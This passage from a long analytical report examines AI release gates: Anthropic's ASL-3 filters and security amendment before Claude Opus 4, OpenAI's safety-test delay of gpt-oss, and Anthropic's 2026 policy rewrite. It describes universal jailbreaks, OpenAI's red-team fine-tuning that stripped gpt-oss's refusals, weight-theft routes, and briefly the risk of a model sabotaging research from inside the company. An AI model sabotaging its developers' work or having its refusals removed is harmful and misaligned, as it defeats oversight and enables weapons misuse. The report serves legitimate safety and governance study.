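The account is detailed and plausible, and Karnofsky took part in much of what it describes. He also had a stake in the argument, because he led the policy rewrite that removed Anthropic's general commitment to delay. He believes the old policy worked mostly by making goals public and much less by threatening to stop a launch, a belief that makes the rewrite easier to defend. But he volunteers that he is unsure whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks was worth all the effort, an awkward admission for someone defending the policy's record.

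Anthropic shares Karnofsky's view that the policy led to stronger safeguards, but there is no good comparison with a developer that lacked such a policy. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also used layered classifiers to screen for dangerous biology in 2025, but OpenAI had its own safety framework.

### Whether the filters delayed the launch

Cooperation between departments is a form of influence, but it does not show that the filters were the binding constraint on the launch.

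Anthropic began preparing well before launch. It published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024 and its classifier research in January 2025. In February, its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported a "substantial probability" that the company's next model would need ASL-3, and "significant progress" towards being ready. Anthropic was also speeding up its work on classifiers. Opus 4 launched three months later, and no published account describes an earlier launch date that the company missed.

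Anthropic may still have finished the safeguards only shortly before the launch. Earlier in May, while the company was finalising them, Kaplan told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers". This suggests that a delay was possible and that executives wanted to avoid one. It doesn't show whether the model or the computing capacity was ready before the safeguards were.

Sonnet 4 came out on the same day as Opus 4, even though it did not need ASL-3 and so would not have been delayed by late filters. If Opus 4 had been waiting only for its filters, Anthropic could have started selling Sonnet 4 earlier. The company may have wanted to announce the two models together, but the shared release is easier to explain if something other than the filters determined the date.

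The filters may even have brought the launch forward, because they let Anthropic release Opus 4 before determining whether it needed ASL-3. Anthropic was still testing this on launch day, and it noted that such assessments take longer as models get closer to a threshold. Without the filters, it would have had to finish the assessment and show that the model fell safely below the ASL-3 threshold before launching. That could have taken many months, as the inconclusive laboratory trial of novices showed.

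### Whether a gate that delays nothing has worked

If Nick Joseph is right that requiring safeguards before launch makes a company fund safety work in time, a launch without delay is the intended result. Anthropic said in its safeguards report that, when it made the ASL-3 commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. By May 2025, skilled people needed dozens of hours to find one for a system of this kind. The requirement appears to have pushed Anthropic to do the safety work in time, provided that Karnofsky is right about why the company did it.

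It is much less clear that the gate would have held back a finished model. The weapons-planning trial left executives room to decide either way. Opus 4 scored below the company's own limit for acceptable risk, so they could have cited that score, judged that the model fell short of the threshold, and launched it under the older protections. To their credit, they took the cautious view instead. But the filters were almost ready, so caution meant little delay. Had the filters been six months away, executives would have faced far more pressure to read the same ambiguous evidence as showing that the model was safe. They could also change the requirements with the board's approval, and Anthropic did narrow a separate security requirement eight days before the launch.

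A late filter might not have caused a long delay in any case. The policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up, such as blocking answers or handing a subject to a weaker model. If I is the date when an interim measure could be ready, the launch date becomes

L = max(M, min(S, I), C)

so a late safeguard (S) delays the launch only if the interim measure is late too. Anthropic already had a prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of attack at the price of refusing far too much. It might have used something similarly blunt on biology questions until the better filters were finished. In that case, the engineers who finished on time mainly spared biologists a great many refusals, and may have saved the company few days or none.

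## Claude Opus 4, 2025: a security requirement changed eight days before launch

ASL-3 required Opus 4 to have misuse filters and to meet a security standard meant to keep people from stealing the model's weights. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights from some of the company's own employees.

The security standard covered storing a model as well as selling it. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it, the company had to find an equally safe interim arrangement or delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model of similar or greater ability. Late security measures could therefore in principle delay the company's research, in addition to the product delay that a late filter could cause.

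### What it takes to protect the weights

The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most would-be thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, its own employees, and governments that hack widely without picking a target. It did not require protection against governments that specifically targeted Anthropic, or against the ten or so private groups with comparable resources. Anthropic studied six routes an attacker might take, such as infecting a laptop or tampering with software the company relies on, and added more than 100 new controls.

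One of these measures is two-person approval for access to the weights, part of Anthropic's plans from October 2024. A hacker who takes over one account still has to get past a second person. But researchers have to wait for a colleague and interrupt that colleague's work. Anthropic had planned to reduce the number of requests by giving researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, but engineers have to build those tools first, and the tools may not support unusual experiments.

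Egress bandwidth controls limit how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. They work because the weights are so large. If the weights take up W bytes and the network lets out at most r bytes a second, a thief needs at least this many seconds to copy them:

T = W / r

A thief copying a one-terabyte model would need about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. At a megabyte a second, it would take more than 11 days, long enough to give the security team a good chance of noticing.

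Such a limit is slow to introduce because ordinary work also sends data out. Before engineers can lower r, they have to find out what leaves the network, who needs it, and what would break. Anthropic said the controls had forced it to learn this. A researcher with a large set of results to move may have to wait or ask for an exception, and every exception is a gap that a thief might use. At launch the controls were still "preliminary", and Anthropic expected it to take time to lower the limits enough to make theft very difficult. It was also still working to reduce exceptions to its security controls in general.

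Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing sensitive code, requiring extra reviews for some changes and cryptographic signatures from engineers. The company used Claude to help with routine reviews and reported no significant loss of engineering speed. It gave no such estimate for two-person approval or the bandwidth limits. Stricter security would hinder researchers much more. For example, a colleague might have to inspect every command run on the weights, or the company might have to cut its offices off from the internet. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

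Under the policy, roughly 5–10% of employees were expected to be needed for security work, and 5.2% were working on it at launch.

### The old wording and the new

The amendment changed one footnote. The table compares the version that Anthropic published in March with the one that replaced it.

| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic promised to reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
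| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone with lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access |

The old exception was for a highly skilled employee whom a government had recruited or coerced. Under the new wording, any employee who can request access to the right systems counts as sophisticated, even if he is an unskilled thief acting alone. Two-person approval is meant to restrain such employees. Anthropic kept that control but no longer had to show that its security would stop them.

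Anthropic published the new policy with a marked-up comparison and called the amendment a "minor revision" on its updates page. Like every amendment, it needed the board's approval.

### Why the timing looked suspicious

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the launch. He said that, ideally, Anthropic would have its security measures ready and the required auditing done before it found that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. Once it made that finding, it had to apply the measures immediately or impose temporary restrictions.

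Anthropic had instead lowered the standard at the last minute. Greenblatt asked why it would do so if its security already met the old one. He suspected that Anthropic's security met only the new standard. In that case, Anthropic might have been violating its own policy between the finding about Opus 4 and the amendment.

He allowed for several ways in which the company could have complied throughout:

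- It may have met the old standard for a while with measures that were too expensive to keep up, and deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.
- A late security review, which the standard did not require, may have found a weakness. Anthropic could then have used temporary protections until the amendment.
- It may have made its finding about Opus 4 after 14 May, so that the old standard never applied. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because it would mean that the company decided within eight days of the launch. Delaying the tests until the standard was lower would have been especially bad.

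The last possibility is more plausible than it sounds. Anthropic had already chosen ASL-3 for its next top model, so work could start before a formal finding. The company has not said when it made that finding.

Greenblatt also doubted that the revision was minor. Anthropic hadn't explained what "systems that process model weights" covered, and he guessed that a large share of technical employees might have access to them. If so, the exception could also weaken protection against outsiders, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. He also noted that employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the company does not aim to prevent such theft, employees will find it harder to argue that its security falls short, and security engineers could lose one of their best arguments for more time.

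Outsiders could not settle the matter because Anthropic had not said how many employees the exception covered, what had prompted it, or why the company believed it had complied before the change. Anthropic promised in its policy an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Employees could report violations anonymously, normally to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also interpreted the policy and helped to propose amendments. Complaints about the officer could go to the board.

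Greenblatt did not think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous, and he considered most other companies' policies worse. He mainly worried that the public would be just as unable to check security once models became more dangerous.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic defended the exception by arguing that theft by employees added little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. With those models, the company worried mostly about a model sabotaging work from inside the company, which could happen without any theft.

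Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about weapons, but replied that somebody might steal a valuable model for other reasons and the copies could then spread. This is a serious weakness in Anthropic's comparison, because the company can patch a jailbreak but cannot recall stolen weights, and one thief who publishes them gives everyone a model without filters. Greenblatt found the argument about automated research much weaker. A less careful or hostile developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security would also have to suffice until models reached the next threshold, and by then they could be far more capable than Opus 4.

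Neither of Anthropic's reasons explains the timing of the change. Both would have applied on 31 March, when the company published version 2.1 with the old footnote. The approaching launch is the obvious candidate for what led Anthropic to revisit the footnote in the following six weeks, but launch preparations could have exposed unclear wording even without a shortfall in security.

### Two interpretations inside the company

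Karnofsky's account from February 2026 supports the idea that the wording was unclear. He recalled that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some thought it should prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. Others thought the standard was never meant to cover such employees. He thinks Anthropic probably met this easier goal and would have done so even without the bandwidth controls.

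This gives another innocent explanation, that the amendment wrote down what part of the company already believed. The policy let the officer or the chief executive settle unintended ambiguities and clarify them in the next update. But Karnofsky's account also supports Greenblatt's argument, because if the stricter interpretation was correct, Anthropic was not close to finishing its security work when it launched Opus 4.

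The confusion made the requirement less useful as a forcing function. Karnofsky thinks such targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as the target for jailbreak resistance turned out to be. Neither interpretation of the security requirement was both, since one was not very ambitious and the other was out of reach. An engineer asking for more time could not point to an agreed standard for when the work was done.

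Karnofsky still credits the policy with prompting a concerted effort across the company, and he thinks it was good that Anthropic built up its security capacity faster as a result. The policy also concentrated the work on model weights and on a few prominent measures, above all the bandwidth controls. He considers those controls a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He had a stake in finding fault with the old policy, but this criticism is specific, and he accepts some of the blame for the emphasis on weights.

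A release gate can therefore bring a safety team more staff and attention, but it can also direct the team's work towards whatever the company has promised in public. Security engineers may have had better uses for some of the time they spent on those promises.

### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Six months after the launch, people still disagreed about whom the footnote covered. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company had promised more than it could deliver. The policy still listed corporate espionage teams among the thieves Anthropic had to guard against. Yet the company ran Claude in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and had just announced that it would use Microsoft's. If a senior executive at one of these companies gave the order, a team could get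 unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights, and a limit on outgoing data offers little protection against that kind of access. Habryka thought competent attackers could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Anthropic had also said in its launch report that partners must have equivalent controls, including approval by more than one person. Another participant noted that Amazon designs its machines so that none of its own staff can read customers' data, and that a security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka was unconvinced, because attackers with physical access have a long record of defeating such protections.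 He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist such attackers.

Clinton later told Habryka that the May amendment dealt with his concern. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and also said that the scenario was outside the policy. On this view, executives at a cloud provider counted as "sophisticated insiders". Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people about the policy, and they had taken "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader meaning exempted 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

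That reply also showed that Karnofsky had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, whereas the footnote referred to access to systems that process the weights. He had asked around and still wasn't sure why the footnote said that.

The difference matters a great deal for cloud providers. If access to the machines is enough, the exception covers many people whom Anthropic neither hired nor vetted. If only authorised access to the weights counts, Anthropic had promised to prevent most of those people from stealing them. It may have been able to do so, as Clinton's first answer implied, but it published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

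Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. He did not consider Anthropic's use of their data centres especially reckless, and thought its security promises had been unrealistic from the start. Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

### Whether the amendment saved the launch date

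Anthropic relaxed a written security requirement and launched the model eight days later. Nobody has shown that it broke the policy before then. The old requirement covered only "most" insider risk, so the company could honestly argue that it had complied. Still, the old footnote exempted only insiders working for a government, so the most natural reading of the requirement included an ordinary employee who decided to steal the weights. Anthropic would probably have struggled to show that it could stop such a person.

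The amendment's effect on the launch date depends on which interpretation of the original requirement would otherwise have prevailed. Under the easier interpretation, security was already ready and the date would have been the same. Under the stricter one, Anthropic might have needed many more months to comply, and the amendment removed the requirement that would have delayed the launch.

Executives would also have had few alternatives to a delay if security fell short. A developer can make up for a late filter by blocking a whole subject, but this does not make up for weak security. The policy's example of an interim security measure was to store the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network, which is hard to do while serving customers from data centres around the world. If Anthropic's leaders believed that the old standard required more than they had, their realistic choices were to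 postpone their most important product or amend the footnote.

The question would be much easier to settle if the public knew when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer concluded that they could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and what their security staff had told them by then about employees with access. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust were entitled to the reports behind the decision, but the public was entitled only to summaries. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's launch-day announcement, listed better protection against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the work the company still had to do.

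## OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025: a delay for tests that could not be done later

Seven weeks after Anthropic launched Opus 4, OpenAI postponed a model days before its planned release to run more safety tests. The model, which OpenAI later named gpt-oss, was its first with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it.

Sam Altman announced the open-weight model on 31 March 2025. He promised "extra work" on safety because people would modify the model after its release, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. OpenAI planned to release it before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June, Altman postponed the release until later in the summer because researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing". He gave no safety reason in his post, which appears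 in PhoneArena's *'Something unexpected': OpenAI delays open-weights model, teases surprise twist* (2025).

OpenAI postponed the release a second time on Friday 11 July. Altman confirmed that the company had planned to launch the following week, but wrote that it now needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) noted that he set no new date. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 18 to 22 days late, depending on which day of that week it had planned to launch.

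### Why the tests had to come first

When customers use a model on a company's own computers, the company can patch a jailbreak, add a classifier, ban an account or withdraw the model. It loses all these options once it publishes the weights. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, said of the company's open-weight model, "This one can't be deprecated." The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the model to remove its refusals, and that OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access.

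Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that would be discovered 30 days after launch, and attackers would find the model useful for two years. Attackers have 30 days to exploit the flaw if the company hosts the model and can fix it immediately upon discovery, but all 730 days if the weights are public. Finding the flaw before launch therefore prevents about 24 times as much exposure for an open-weight model as for a hosted one. Real fixes are imperfect and attackers move on to newer models, but the difference would usually still be large.

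Releasing a model's weights gives testers a much stronger argument for more time. When testers of a hosted model ask for another two weeks, an executive can offer to launch now, keep testing and fix whatever turns up. That offer is no use with open weights, and both sides know that the developer can act on test results only before release.

The three extra weeks also probably cost OpenAI little income, though it lost some publicity and goodwill. OpenAI was giving the model away and, as Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, could not afford to release one that competed with its paid products. Testers might have had less success asking for three weeks on a flagship product. The year before, OpenAI had given its testers only one week with GPT-4o.

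A company can also launch a model before it releases the weights, which is the irreversible step. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model and promised the weights for 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Whatever Moonshot's reason, a gap like this lets a company launch on time and still test for some days before it gives up control of the model.

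### Testing the model as an attacker would change it

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss and whether releasing it would add much to what people could already do with other open models. The researchers played the attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

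The first step easily cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the original training data and roughly halved the amount used from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced this way. The protections built into the weights therefore offered little assurance against a determined attacker, and the case for release depended on the model not being capable enough to do serious harm.

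A model rated High would have needed adequate safeguards before release, and nobody had a proven way to stop people from retraining an open model. Wallace and colleagues expected that developers would need new methods to release more capable open models safely. A High result would probably have stopped the release altogether, and there was no fixed date by which engineers could have solved the problem.

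OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a biology test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was good at answering written questions about biological weapons but poor at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one test of finding such mistakes, every model OpenAI tried scored below the median expert's 42%. On external tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on average.

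The hacking results were more reassuring. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Extra training in hacking helped little, because the model mostly failed for reasons not specific to hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

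To answer the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but at least one of the Chinese models came close on most tests. The researchers did not retrain the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss would add.

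OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after the retraining. Wallace and colleagues report that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They also list reasons why a real attacker might do better, including the researchers' own small training sets and simple tools. Comparing each model with its rivals can also justify a long series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, so the researchers want companies to consider a model's absolute danger as well.

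### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. It did not ask them to repeat the experiments, explaining in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and expertise. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent.

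Some of these changes affected the experiments. OpenAI trained the model on more examples of faulty laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attacker stronger. It also added a test based on procedures that experts had used themselves and that weren't available online, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Other changes clarified the results, for instance by separating refusals from wrong answers.

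OpenAI rejected three urgent requests. It declined to let the model attempt every test repeatedly and keep the best attempt, because it expected little gain. It also declined to compare refusals in open and closed models. It kept a test of laboratory procedures in its criteria for High, although a reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. METR (2025) had considered this test especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

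The reviewers had little power to delay the release. They could improve the tests, but OpenAI considered only requests that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. Its instructions had initially invited suggestions for safeguards, but OpenAI later removed such suggestions from the scope.

Outsiders also couldn't find out what result would have stopped the release. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had it edit a passage about these criteria to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version, saying that drafts were confidential. Outsiders therefore have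 to trust that OpenAI's leaders did not relax the standard as the launch approached.

### Whether Kimi K2 caused the delay

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, and Altman postponed gpt-oss later the same day. Moonshot claimed that K2 beat other open models in some areas and rivalled leading American models at tasks such as coding, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot AI releases open-source model to reclaim market position* (2025). Many people suspected that OpenAI had delayed its model to avoid an embarrassing comparison.

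The only published evidence that this was the reason is the timing. *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* (Interconnects) reports that someone at OpenAI called the rumour "very likely not true" in conversation, though an employee would have reason to deny it. Gizmodo (2025) described the theory as online speculation that OpenAI had not confirmed. Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* presented the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep up with Chinese companies, but did not show that competition had caused it. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, makes the rival Qwen models.

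OpenAI did care about these rivals. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that at the August launch OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese open models on ordinary performance tests. But delaying the release was a poor way to avoid that comparison, since Chinese companies were releasing new models quickly. K2 and gpt-oss also suited different users. K2 has about a trillion parameters, or individual weights, while the larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion and can run on a single high-end chip.

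Yuchen Jin gave a third explanation on X on 13 July, writing that OpenAI had "realized a big issue just before release". He was repeating what he had heard from others, and said he could not reveal the cause, which he called absurd. The claim is too vague to check, but it is compatible with Altman's statement, because the issue might have been a dangerous behaviour that required both a repair and new tests. Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI might have to retrain the model and delay its release until close to the autumn. The August release makes a smaller repair more likely.

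Kimi K2 had one documented effect on the release, making gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison. When SecureBio finished its analysis, K2 was not yet out and the main open rival was DeepSeek R1-0528. The retrained gpt-oss beat R1 by about three to five points, even when R1 could search the web. OpenAI then tested K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking and found that they had caught up enough that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in dangerous areas of biology. If OpenAI had launched in mid-July as planned, it would have had a weaker argument that the release added little risk.

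### Which task set the date

OpenAI did not need as much computing capacity for this launch as for a new ChatGPT model, because users could run gpt-oss on their own machines. The date depended mainly on when the model was finished, including any repairs (M), when the tests and their review were finished (T), and the earliest date that executives wanted for business reasons (B):

L = max(M, T, B)

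Suppose executives were willing to launch in mid-July, engineers fixed a fault by 30 July, and the advisory group finished its review on 5 August. The tests would then account for only the last six days of the delay.

Some testing took place after the postponement, since OpenAI's staff could not have tested K2 before Moonshot released it on 11 July. This doesn't prove that the release was waiting for the tests, because a team might add another rival model to a comparison while colleagues fix a fault. The outside review may also have overlapped with the delay. Fourteen business days from 11 July would have ended on 31 July, shortly before the launch. But neither METR nor OpenAI has said when the review took place, and its first materials concerned an older model, so it may have begun much earlier.

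Staff may also have been short of time. On 17 July, the week it had originally planned to release gpt-oss, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology. The same biology testers and advisory group probably had to work on both. In that case, OpenAI might have been able to release gpt-oss sooner by hiring more testers or postponing ChatGPT agent.

The best internal evidence would be the launch team's dated list of unfinished tasks from 11 July to 5 August, including when engineers settled on the final weights and when the advisory group approved them.

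| Cause of the delay | What the list would show |
|---|---|
| Safety tests | The final weights were ready by mid-July, and the advisory group approved them shortly before launch |
| Technical fault | Engineers were still repairing the model in late July, and any late tests were waiting for the repair |
| Competition | The model and the tests were both finished well before 5 August, and executives chose to wait |

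Safety testing is the best-supported of the three explanations. Altman gave it publicly, it was reasonable because the release could not be reversed, and at least some of the tests ran during the delay. He had also postponed the same model in June without mentioning safety, although the reason he gave then was flattering. A technical fault remains quite possible, alone or together with the tests. The competition theory has the least evidence, but OpenAI could have finished the model and tests by late July and still held the launch for a convenient date. It released GPT-5, its next flagship model, two days after gpt-oss.

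## Anthropic's policy change, 2026: dropping a gate that could not be met

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its general commitment to pause until the required safeguards were ready. The policy had tied future models to safeguards that nobody knew how to build in time. OpenAI had faced an easier problem with gpt-oss, which it postponed by about three weeks, citing tests that its staff knew how to run.

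### What the next safety levels would have required

The old policy had capability thresholds above the ones that concerned Claude Opus 4. One covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic had left the matching safeguards, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined. According to Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, people generally took them to mean protecting model weights from theft by state-backed attackers, and perhaps resisting jailbreaks by the same attackers. Without that protection, Anthropic would have to pause. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years.

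RAND, an American research organisation, has a scale for the security of model weights. Its highest level, SL5, requires stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. In explaining its policy change, Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Nobody could estimate when SL5 would be ready, as engineers usually can for a late filter. In the formula L = max(M, S, C), the launch (L) has no date if the safeguard (S) has none, and Anthropic could not have fixed this by hiring more engineers.

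The finding that Anthropic quoted covers only SL5, but Williams and Freund equate the old policy's ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level lower on RAND's scale. The case that SL4 could not be met rests mainly on Karnofsky's judgement. He saw no plausible way to keep out state-backed attackers within two years except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He was well placed to know, but he had been arguing for the policy change for a year.

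A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. The 2023 version had allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

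Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Pause training and deployment | Pause only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against state attackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the industry |
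| Model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's work | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level | No separate requirement |
| ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required |

The requirement in the third row was the closest to taking effect, as the difficult judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 had shown two weeks earlier. The practical loss was limited, because Anthropic now covers sabotage risk in its Risk Reports.

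Anthropic justified the split by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

The policy still requires delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic clearly leads in automating AI research. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a comparable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then wait until its own protections are at least as good. Companies rarely know this much about each other's unreleased models and safeguards, and Karnofsky himself expects these commitments, as written, to do little good or harm. If a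 single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must try hard to match it but need not delay.

Anthropic replaced the general gate with promises to publish its safety goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap and to assess its models in Risk Reports. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how dangerous the models are in absolute terms and why their benefits justify the risk. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those models pose significant extra dangers. A finding of high risk does not automatically stop a launch.

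Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits too much for an independent researcher to judge it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do not have to wait for the review and will normally have made their decision by then, though a critical review could embarrass them.

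### How later versions changed the thresholds

The new policy can still require Anthropic to delay a model, but only if someone has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. Any delay therefore depends on how that threshold is defined, and Anthropic has revised the definition twice.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling progress itself. Version 3.1, from 2 April, specified progress. This is the higher bar, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which companies normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient:

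normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Version 3.4, from 8 July, excludes cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose progress would have fallen from a factor of 9 a year to 3 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9. They have doubled the rate of progress, since it would take two years at a factor of 3 to reach 3 × 3 = 9, but progress is no faster than before, so the model does not cross the threshold. A model can also cross the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

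Anthropic says that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration and has been difficult to define. This explanation is plausible, but both changes also make a compulsory delay less likely. The definition could soon matter, because in November METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

Version 3.3, from 26 May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The original threshold was a model that could significantly help expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model has to replace expertise that only a few hundred specialists have, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, so it is hard to say whether models will cross the threshold sooner or later than before. A model that crosses it must have protections as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range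 of uses, which could give engineers more filters to finish before a launch.

The other changes affect release decisions less directly. Version 3.2 gives the trust a veto over the choice of outside reviewers, but not over launches. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it, and the current text says the company would "strongly consider" doing so. Safety staff can cite that sentence when arguing for a pause, but executives can still decide against one.

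### Why an unreachable target can weaken safety work

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. By 2026 he thought that the targets for the next levels were ambitious but, unlike the one for jailbreak resistance, not achievable. They were based on what would make the risk low, without regard to what a company could build in time.

He thought these targets had two bad effects. First, work lost its urgency. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Neither gave them a deadline they could work towards. He compared this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for a world record.

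The second was pressure on the company's assessments of its own models. A finding that a model had crossed a higher threshold could force a pause, and he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find instead that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

The length of the potential delay explains much of this pressure. Suppose that staff see an even chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A cautious finding might delay the launch by two weeks if the required filter is nearly finished, but by two years if the model needs protection from foreign intelligence services.

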